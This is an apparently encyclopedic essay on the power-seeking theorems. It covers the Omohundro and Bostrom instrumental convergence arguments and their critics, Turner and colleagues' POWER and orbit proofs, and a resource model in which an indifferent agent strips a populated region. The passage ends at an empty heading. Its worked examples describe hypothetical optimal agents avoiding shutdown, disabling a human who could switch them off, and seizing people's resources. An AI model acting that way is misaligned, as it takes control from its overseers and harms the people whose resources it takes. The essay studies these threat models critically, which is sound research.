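# Theorems on power-seeking: what they prove about optimal agents and what they imply for trained ones

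## What does it mean to say that most goals lead to power-seeking?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping one's choices open, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use it to explain why a machine with a harmless task might still resist shutdown or take things people need. The early arguments for it were mostly verbal, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of the thesis by proving that, in certain environments, most reward functions (numerical statements of a goal) make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Later theorems covered agents that fall short of optimal and agents that learned a goal in training. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about what these results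 imply for the systems people actually build.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, illustrated the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very badly by its goal, and a capable planner will look for actions that score better. The same reasoning applies to resources, because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. A robot that values only chess gives no weight to whoever had those resources before.

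The argument assumes a system that pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro offered a reason to expect one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and other people can exploit the inconsistency for money. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. In the limit, he argued, it would behave as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for its desirability. Much of the argument depends on this step, since a system that never becomes so consistent might not show the drives.

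Later writers usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it makes success more likely under many different final goals and in many different situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. His candidates were survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, if an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can act to achieve it then if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers attached no value to its survival.

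Bostrom qualified each item. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or has rivals who got to them first. But even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. On Bostrom's account, an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could do so in order to count them again and again, as long as no other action scored higher.

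Phrases like "a wide range" and "almost any" don't specify how to count goals, and there are clearly exceptions. Omohundro himself mentioned one in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, and set it aside as irrelevant to most real systems. That may be right, but it is a prediction about which goals engineers will choose that logic alone cannot establish.

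### The charge of anthropomorphism

Many critics see this as a projection of human ambition onto machines. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. In their view, people associate the two because humans descend from violent social primates, among whom intelligence brought dominance and helped individuals reproduce. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. In a passage included in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained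 that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

This argument mostly fails as a reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, because neither of them assumes an instinct. Bostrom begins his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, and his examples of possible AI goals include counting the grains of sand on a particular island. He objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a humanlike urge, and points out that most people file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue from the premise that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals, but Bostrom defends the same premise as one of his paper's two theses. To refute him, they would have to show that a goal supplied from outside gives an agent no reason to survive, and facts about evolution do not show that.

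Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, comes closer to being right. In the full essay, published by Human Progress, he accepts that the argument doesn't require malice but disputes its use of the word "goal". He argues that an animal's goals persist across situations because nearly every animal must stay alive to reproduce, while a chess program has a goal only for the length of a game, or perhaps of a move. No chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver mate. Boudry adds that today's language models answer when queried and are indifferent to interruption. He recommends that designers keep it that way by making every goal conditional and time-bounded, pursued only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions.

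The chess engine is a good counterexample to a careless reading of Omohundro, but it differs from his chess robot in an important way. The engine deals only with board positions and can only make chess moves, so the power switch is not part of the problem it solves, whereas Omohundro's robot acts in a world that contains the switch. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of system people will build. Boudry's remark about language models is also an empirical claim that experiments can test. The rest of the disagreement is easier to discuss with a precise model of an agent's situation.

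### A five-state example

Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, or MDP. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions (the choices open to it) and the probabilities of each action leading from one state to another.

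A five-state MDP illustrates the argument. The agent begins in "start" and can go to "off" or "hub". From hub, it must go to A or B. Off, A and B are terminal states, which means the agent can never leave them. Off represents shutdown, which researchers usually model as a terminal state. Hub represents staying in operation with a choice still to make, and A and B are lasting outcomes that the agent can reach only by staying in operation. Each action in the example has only one possible result, though the theorems also allow for chance.

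A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Only start and hub offer a choice, with two actions each, so there are four policies. Under two of them, the agent goes straight to off and never reaches hub, the only state where those two policies differ. The agent therefore has three distinct paths: straight to off, through hub to A, or through hub to B.

The reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number for how good it is by that goal. Because the goal is separate from the environment, we can hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and see what the best behaviours have in common. A claim about "most goals" requires this comparison.

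The last ingredient is the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. A reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. An optimal policy is one that earns the most discounted reward possible for a given reward function and discount rate.

Suppose the rewards are 0.6 at off, 0.9 at A, 0.2 at B and 0 at start and hub. The agent collects the reward of its terminal state again at every step it spends there. With γ = 0.9, the two best courses compare as follows:

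- going to off earns 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 5.4;
- going through hub to A earns 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 7.29.

The optimal policy avoids shutdown when γ is above 2/3. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 0.6 for off and 0.45 for A, so shutdown is optimal. A lies one step further away, and this agent discounts later rewards too heavily for the reward at A to make up for the delay. When γ = 1, researchers compare policies by their long-run average reward, so the extra step makes no difference and only the rewards at off, A and B matter.

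The reward function in this example gives no reward for survival. Hub has a reward of zero, and off has three times the reward of B. A farsighted agent goes to hub only because it can reach A from there. It would also go to hub if B had the highest reward, which makes this a small example of instrumental convergence. The exception is when off has a higher reward than both A and B, in which case a policy that maximises average reward goes to off.

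Going to hub is "power-seeking" in the sense that Turner and colleagues give the term. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which money increases and physical restraint reduces. They measure it with a quantity written POWER, roughly the value that an optimal agent can obtain from a state, averaged over many reward functions. An action seeks power, relative to another, if it leads to states with more POWER, and hub generally has more than off. Power in this sense need not be power over others. The example contains no one whom the agent could overpower, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They also use "most" in a technical sense. They rearrange which states get which rewards and count the results, but they don't estimate how often engineers would produce each arrangement.

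### Three claims that people run together

The claim that most goals lead to power-seeking may mean that power would help with most goals, that an agent acting optimally for most goals would seek power, or that an agent people actually train would seek it. Bostrom's formulation starts with what would help and uses the word "implying" to connect it to what agents are likely to do.

Power can help with a goal and still not be worth seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, and that he would nonetheless not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The five-state example can represent this. Keep the rewards as before, with γ = 0.9, but let hub carry a reward of −3, as if the agent had to commit a theft to get there. Hub is still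 the only route to A, the best outcome on offer. But the course through hub now earns 7.29 − 2.7 = 4.59, less than the 5.4 from going to off, so the optimal policy accepts shutdown. (With γ = 1 it would go to hub after all, since a cost paid once vanishes in a long-run average. A good deal can hang on the discount rate.)

The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about optimal agents. The charge of anthropomorphism has little force against it, because an optimal policy follows from the MDP and the reward function without any assumption about psychology. People mostly dispute the further step from optimal agents to trained ones. A public argument from 2019, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, shows how easy it is to confuse claims about optimal agents with claims about trained ones.

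In that exchange the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy MDP in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal policy presses the button, without any hatred or survival instinct. Zador denied that this was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that it was optimal in the MDP he had defined, and he was right, because Zador had described a different environment. LeCun did not contest the calculation. He objected that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that engineers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared. He compared the worry to observing that cars without brakes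 would kill people. Russell replied that Facebook had in fact given a system with billions of users the wrong objective, maximising clicks, and had later stopped. This last disagreement was about the competence of designers, which no theorem about optimal policies could settle.

Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, though they concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but their proofs do not cover that case. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

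Optimal and trained agents also come about in different ways. The environment, the reward function and the discount rate together determine which policies are optimal. Training adjusts an agent's behaviour in the situations that come up during training. The agent may do less well than an optimal policy even in those situations, and in others it may do something that the reward never shaped. If every training run in the five-state example began at hub, the agent would get plenty of practice at choosing between A and B, but its reward would never have depended on whether it goes to off.

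## How was the idea modelled before the theorems?

Before Turner and colleagues, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled instrumental convergence mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using an agent that gathers resources. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to answer the objection to Omohundro and Bostrom that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone.

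### A universe divided into regions

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the action determines the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to share among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Whatever resources come out of a region go back into the pool, so the agent can use energy from one region to do work in another. Regions don't affect each other in any other way.

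The agent's goal is a utility function that adds up over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i, and only the final states count. The agent picks the strategy with the highest U among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if the region's final state does not affect U.

The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". This is a course of action within one region that returns the resources put into it at every step and yields something new in at least one step. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Strictly, a panel that takes several steps to return that energy doesn't meet the definition, unless building it and recovering the energy count as a single step. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

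### Why indifference does not protect a region

Suppose that people live in region h. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from h. The main theorem applies if there is a cheap lunch in h and a plan b for the other regions that meet three conditions:

- the cheap lunch uses only resources that b leaves idle;
- it yields the extra resources that b needs;
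- U(b) > u, so the extra resources make a better result possible elsewhere.

If the agent is indifferent to h, every optimal strategy then includes at least one action that extracts new resources from h.

The proof relies on the agent's indifference to h, which means that region adds the same constant c to the agent's total utility whatever happens there. Plan b together with the cheap lunch yields U(b) + c, while a strategy that takes nothing from h yields at most u + c. The constant cancels, so any gain elsewhere, however small, justifies taking the resources. If the resources bring no gain, some optimal strategy still takes them, since doing so doesn't lower the total, but another may leave them where they are.

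Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to agents that care about the state of h. Let Δ be the most that the state of h can change the agent's utility. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes something from h, because the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose in h.

These results are weaker than the paper's informal claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". One productive action in h is enough to satisfy the theorem, and that action could be harmless, such as buying something from the people who live there.

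### The Bit Universe

In the paper's example, the Bit Universe, the agent strips a region almost bare. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by that region's weight.

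Two regions of three cells are enough to see how this works. Call them the workshop and the village. The workshop starts as 0, 0, 0 and has weight 1. The village starts as 1, 0, 1, and the people who live there want it to stay that way. The best strategy depends on the weight the agent gives to the village:

| Village's weight | Village at the end | Workshop at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
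| 0 | X, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | X, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | X, X, 1 | 7 |

Without energy from the village, the agent can only burn one workshop cell to change another, which leaves a single 1 in the workshop, so u = 1. Burning the whole village gives it enough energy for three 1s, so U(b) = 3. With a weight of 0.4, the village can make a difference of at most Δ = 1.2. Since 3 is more than 1 + 1.2, the extended theorem applies, and the agent burns the whole village even though it attaches some value to it. With a weight of 2, Δ is 6 and the theorem no longer applies. The agent takes no energy from the village, but it burns a workshop cell to change the village's 0 into a 1, which the villagers did not want either.

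Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version for an agent that is indifferent only to h. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy leaves at most one cell in h unburned. Suppose a strategy left two. If a 0 remained outside h, the agent could have burned one of the two to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned a cell outside h, and it could have burned one of the two instead. If the cell outside h was a 0, the agent could then have burned the other to turn that 0 into a 1.

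Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave h alone, whatever its values. This is slightly too strong, because the agent with weight 2 would leave alone a village that started as 1, 1, 1. But it would do so only because the villagers wanted exactly what the agent counts. They think such a match is unlikely in reality, since human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them.

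### What the model assumes

The model assumes that resources exist and that the agent can use them wherever it likes. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused. The paper acknowledges that its theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

It is hard to say whether a region full of people would be a cheap lunch, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would be. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold around 10⁸ joules more in chemical energy. They add that the greater energy available in space is not enough to show that an agent would leave the Earth alone, because it could take both. One would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would use up more resources than it yielded.

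That is correct within the model, but human resistance would add to the resources needed for seizure, and the paper doesn't estimate by how much. It accepts that trade may be the most efficient way to get resources from people as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Its prediction of seizure applies to a machine that is already that powerful.

The form of the utility function also excludes some kinds of agent. Only final states count, so an agent can object to a theft only if it leaves a trace in the final state. And because the regions' utilities are added together, how much the agent values the workshop's output can't depend on whether the villagers agreed to it.

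The paper also lists other limits of the model. The agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, for instance by adding a state of some region in which the agent's actions stop having any effect. The model is therefore much more useful for studying resources than for studying shutdown, which became central in the work of Turner and colleagues.

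### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest criticism of the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He judges them by whether they support a demanding claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts the result about indifferent agents but finds it unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The case for AI risk is supposed to cover many kinds of agent, including some that care about people. The extended theorem covers some of those, but in his view it shows only that an agent will accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another, which most people sometimes do and should. A catastrophe requires tradeoffs large enough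 to disempower humanity. Philosophers have several ways to rule those out, such as moral constraints, extra weight for whoever is worst off, or an upper limit on utility. He finds no argument that a superintelligent agent would be too simple to use them.

Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe. Designers would presumably give the human region a high weight, and resources would then flow into it. The example above partly supports him, because a weight of 2 stops the agent from burning the village. But the agent still overwrites the village's pattern, so a high weight protects people only if the agent's utility for their region is close to what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert that it would not be close, and Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support this claim.

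As one remedy, he proposes that the agent estimate how likely humans are to judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose estimated likelihood falls below a threshold. An agent with that rule no longer picks the highest-scoring strategy its resources allow, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The remedy's success would depend on how reliable those estimates remain when a capable agent searches for acts that pass the test.

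I would put the model's contribution more narrowly than its authors do: indifference alone gives an agent no reason to leave people's resources untouched.

### Empowerment

In the region model, resources matter because they make more actions possible, but the model has no measure of how much control an agent has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed such a measure in *Empowerment* in 2005, for a different purpose. They wanted a single utility function that could guide any animal or robot without a designer adjusting it for each task. They noticed that good positions often leave many options open. Players of the board game Othello, for example, improved their strategy when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves available to them.

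Their measure comes from information theory. It treats the agent's next n actions as a message and the reading of its sensors n steps later as the signal received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the reading can carry about the actions:

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the later reading, and I is the mutual information between them, measured in bits. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. If the world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

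In the five-state example, suppose the agent can see which state it is in. At off it has no choice, so its empowerment is zero. At hub it can reach A or B, so its empowerment is one bit. At start its empowerment depends on n. If n = 1, it can reach off or hub, which gives one bit. If n = 2, it can reach off, A or B, which gives about 1.58 bits.

This dependence on n is one of the reasons why Turner and colleagues prefer POWER, their average of the value an optimal agent can obtain. Suppose an agent can step into either of two side rooms but must then step back to where it was. It has one bit of empowerment when n is odd, because it can end up in two places, and none when n is even, because it can only end up where it started. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as n grows, whereas POWER approaches a definite value as the discount rate approaches 1.

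Their other objection is that empowerment can overlook choices made along the way. A small example based on theirs has two stages, each with a left and a right state. The second-stage states are terminal. From one starting position, the agent's first choice also fixes the second, because left leads only to left and right only to right. From another, the agent can choose freely at both stages. Both positions give one bit of empowerment for every n, because from either one the agent can reach two states at any given time.

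POWER is higher where the agent can choose freely. Suppose that the left state in the first stage and the right state in the second each carry a reward of 1, and that γ = 0.9. An agent that chooses freely collects both rewards, for a total of 0.9 + 8.1 = 9. An agent whose first choice fixes the second must give up one reward and gets at most 8.1. For other reward functions the two positions may be equally good, but the free agent never does worse, so its average over reward functions is higher.

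Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is easy to fix. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for a version of empowerment that uses the whole sequence of sensor readings instead of the last one. With that version, the free agent can produce four sequences and the other agent only two, so their empowerment is two bits and one bit. A deeper difference is that POWER depends on which goals are included in the average, while empowerment doesn't involve goals.

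Neither measure by itself shows that an agent will try to increase it. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that an agent maximise empowerment directly, not as a means to another goal.

### The turnpike in economics

Economists had found a similar pattern decades earlier. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name "turnpike" to the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who were studying how an economy should build up capital. They drew a comparison with a turnpike, a fast toll road, that runs beside a network of minor roads. The turnpike is quicker for a long journey, even if it adds some distance at either end, but it may not be for a short one. Similarly, a planner with enough time should move the economy close to its path of fastest growth and leave that path only near the end, whatever mix of capital the planner wants in the final year.

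Turner and colleagues cite this work as a precedent, in particular McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976), which proves theorems of this kind for a model of growth that changes over time but involves no uncertainty. These results closely resemble instrumental convergence, since planners with different destinations spend most of the journey on the same road. Distance also matters in the five-state example, where only a farsighted agent found the longer route through hub worthwhile.

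Later versions of the theory give precise bounds. Trélat and Zuazua study systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs over a long period T. They prove that the distance between the optimal path and a fixed steady state at time t is at most a constant times e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)), for some positive ν. The bound is very small except near the beginning and end of the period. It holds for every starting point and destination, but the steady state depends on the planner's costs, so planners with different costs may have different turnpikes. Turner and colleagues had to compare agents whose reward functions differ in every state.

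## Why do most reward functions favour keeping options open?

Turner and colleagues first list the courses of action open to the agent, ignoring rewards, and then ask how many reward functions would favour each one. Once the terms are defined, the main proof takes only a few lines.

### Options as visit distributions

A policy's visit distribution is the discounted count of how often it visits each state. A visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, and where the environment involves chance the count is an expected one. In the five-state example with γ = 0.9, the three courses from start have these visit distributions:

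| Course | start | hub | off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to off | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| through hub to A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| through hub to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). A course's value under a reward function is the sum of each count multiplied by that state's reward. With a reward of 0.9 at A and 0 at start and hub, the middle row gives 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29, as before.

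The set F(s) of visit distributions available from a state s represents the agent's options there. The agent has three options at start, two at hub and one at off.

Some options are never strictly better than all the others, whatever the reward function and discount rate. Turner and colleagues call these options dominated and the rest non-dominated. For example, suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms indefinitely or walk back and forth between them. Walking back and forth is dominated, because the agent would do at least as well by settling in the room with the higher reward. It would be non-dominated if the agent could visit one of the rooms but not stay there, since it might then be the only way to keep collecting a high reward. All three options in the table are non-dominated.

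### The probability that an action is optimal

Suppose we don't know the agent's reward function but can describe our uncertainty with a probability distribution D over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action is the probability, under D, that at least one optimal policy takes it. When two actions tie, both count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

In the five-state example, going to off is better than going to hub when

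R(off) > (1 − γ)R(hub) + γ max(R(A), R(B)).

If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, because one uniform draw averages 1/2 and the larger of two averages 2/3. Since R(off) is also uniform, the probability that it falls below the right-hand side equals that average, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/6. Going to hub is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 at γ = 0, where only the next step's reward counts, 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and 2/3 at γ = 1.

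A different D can reverse this. If we are certain that the agent gets reward only at off, going to off is optimal with probability 1.

### POWER

The definition of POWER starts from the optimal value V*(s, γ), the highest total discounted reward an agent can earn from state s under a given reward function. The simplest version would average this value over the reward functions in D.

This average has two defects. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). The final definition corrects both:

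POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes one visit from the total and leaves γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales the remaining visits to add up to 1. POWER is then a weighted average of the rewards an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards, averaged again over goals. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so they can define it at γ = 0 and γ = 1 as a limit.

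For independent uniform rewards, the calculation goes as follows:

- At off, V* is R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) and rescaling leaves R(off), which averages 1/2.
- At hub, V* is R(hub) + (γ/(1 − γ)) max(R(A), R(B)). Subtracting R(hub) and rescaling leaves the larger of R(A) and R(B), which averages 2/3.

So off has a POWER of 1/2 and hub has a POWER of 2/3, whatever the discount rate. The POWER of start depends on γ, and at γ = 1 it is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. The agent therefore loses POWER whether it goes to off or hub. Going to hub still counts as power-seeking, because the definition only compares actions with each other.

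Another result is that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, that is one per cent of the range. So a farsighted agent can lose a lot of POWER in a single step only if it can't be certain of undoing that step with its next one.

The definition also credits the agent with knowledge it may not have. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under that variant, an agent also gains power by learning how its environment works.

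### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A figure such as 2/3 depends on D, and one may reasonably question the assumption that rewards are independent and uniform. Under a distribution that puts all its weight on the off state, that state has the highest POWER. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

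A permutation of the states rearranges which states get which rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that it can become in this way. The reward function from earlier, with 0.6 at off, 0.9 at A, 0.2 at B and 0 at start and hub, has 60 members in its orbit. Six of them keep the zeros in place and only rearrange the rewards of the terminal states:

| off | A | B | Best average reward |
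|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | off |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | off |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | through hub |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | through hub |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | through hub |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | through hub |

Off is best in two of these six, and in 20 of the full 60.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. For a claim to hold for most reward functions, at least as many members must agree with it as disagree, and this must be true in every orbit. Members for which the two sides are exactly equal don't vote. In symbols, f₁ is at least f₂ for most reward functions if every orbit satisfies

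(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

This is weaker in one respect than "most" in ordinary English, because it also holds when equal numbers of reward functions favour each side. A reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit, and it favours neither side, so it satisfies any "most" claim trivially. Reward functions that favour neither side can also be common within an orbit. A reward of 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of five members, one for each state. By average reward, the two that reward A or B favour hub, and the one that rewards off favours off. The two that reward start or hub favour neither, because the agent only passes through those states.

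In another respect the definition is very demanding, because it applies to every orbit. If a "most" claim is true, there is no special family of rewards whose rearrangements mostly favour off. However, the count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, however likely people are to specify it.

The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, where each member of the orbit is a rearranged distribution. A single known reward function is the case where D puts all its weight on one function. If D instead draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states changes nothing. The orbit then has only one member, so a claim about "most" members is an inequality that holds for D itself. This is why hub had to have at least as much POWER as off in the uniform case.

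### The swapping proof

The proof uses involutions, which are permutations that swap some pairs of states and leave the rest alone, so applying one twice restores the original arrangement. One set of options contains a copy of a second set if an involution turns the second into part of the first. For example, swapping off and A turns the only long-run outcome at off, "stay at off", into "stay at A", which is available through hub. The long-run outcomes available through hub therefore contain a copy of the outcome at off.

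Let S be the smaller set of options and L the larger one, and let φ be an involution that turns S into a part of L. Write V(S, R) for the value of the best option in S under reward function R, and φR for the reward function after the exchange. Suppose that R favours the smaller set, so V(S, R) > V(L, R). Two facts then follow:

- V(L, φR) ≥ V(S, R). L includes a relabelled version of every option in S, and that version earns under the relabelled rewards exactly what the original earned under R.
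- V(S, φR) ≤ V(L, R). Exchanging the states again restores R and turns each option in S into an option in L, so nothing in S can earn more under φR than the best option in L earns under R.

Together these give

V(L, φR) ≥ V(S, R) > V(L, R) ≥ V(S, φR).

So φR favours the larger set, L. Different reward functions also remain different after the exchange, so each member of the orbit that favours S has its own partner that favours L. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favour L as favour S.

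In the table above, exchanging the rewards of off and A turns the first row, where off is best, into the third, where A is best. But the same exchange does not turn every row that favours hub into one that favours off. In the last row, B is still best after the exchange, so the agent still goes through hub. Rows like this give the larger set its surplus. Exchanging off and B would also have worked, which gives each row that favours off two partners, but the proof needs only one suitable exchange and guarantees only that the larger set at least ties.

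Almost the same argument works for POWER, because averaging over a distribution preserves each step of the inequality. It doesn't depend on any assumptions about survival or resources. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later showed that the agent doesn't have to choose optimally either, provided that permuting its goal can redirect its decisions in a similar way.

Optimality needs one more condition, because an action is optimal only if no alternative is better. Suppose start had a third action leading straight to A. Exchanging the rewards of off and A would make A attractive, but a discounting agent might then go there directly and never enter hub. The theorems about optimality rule this out by requiring the exchange to leave the competing options unchanged.

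### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 shows that if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options in F(s′), then state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The copy doesn't need to include dominated options because they never affect the optimal value.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state. Suppose that the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Two conclusions follow at every discount rate, each with its own condition:

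- If the agent cannot return to the state after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If the agent can get to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions now, or another action with exactly the same effect, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

Both propositions have a stricter form that applies when the larger set has a non-dominated option left over after the copying. The reverse "most" claim is then false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So the orbits cannot all be tied, though some may be.

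These conditions are hard to meet, and the five-state example fails them. In the first table, the course to off has counts in two columns and the course to A has counts in three. Exchanging states can move counts between columns but cannot change how many columns have them. Adding a state called "countdown" between start and off fixes this, because shutting down then takes as long as reaching A. With γ = 0.9, the course to off now has counts of 1 at start, 0.9 at countdown and 8.1 at off. Exchanging countdown with hub and off with A turns this into the course to A. Proposition 6.9 then applies, and going to hub is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate.

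Without the countdown, hub still has at least as much POWER as off for most distributions at every γ. The definition of POWER subtracts the current state's reward, so the comparison is only between R(off) and the larger of R(A) and R(B), and the swapping proof applies directly. But Proposition 6.9 does not determine which action is optimal.

In an example from Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent can shut down immediately or go through a corridor to a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has two positions. The agent can stay in either position on the right, but on the left it can stay in only one and must leave the other at once. For uniform rewards at γ = 1, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown, about 0.58 in the left-hand position where the agent can stay, and about 0.67 in either position on the right. Because the right side contains a copy of the left, Proposition 6.9 shows that,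 at every discount rate, going right rather than left is optimal for most reward functions.

When restating the result, Thorstad adds that going left also beats shutdown at every discount rate. The proposition doesn't support that, because the corridor has no counterpart on the way to shutdown. With average reward, the corridor no longer matters, and his rankings can be recovered pair by pair. In his example, shutdown has a reward of 3, both positions on the left have 2, and both on the right have 1. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one position on the right makes going right best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the left-hand position where the agent can stay makes going left best.

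Even then, it does not follow that most reward functions rank the three in the order right, left, shutdown, because the reward functions that prefer right to left need not be the ones that prefer left to shutdown. Turner and colleagues make the same point about comparisons of POWER.

### Average reward and Theorem 6.13

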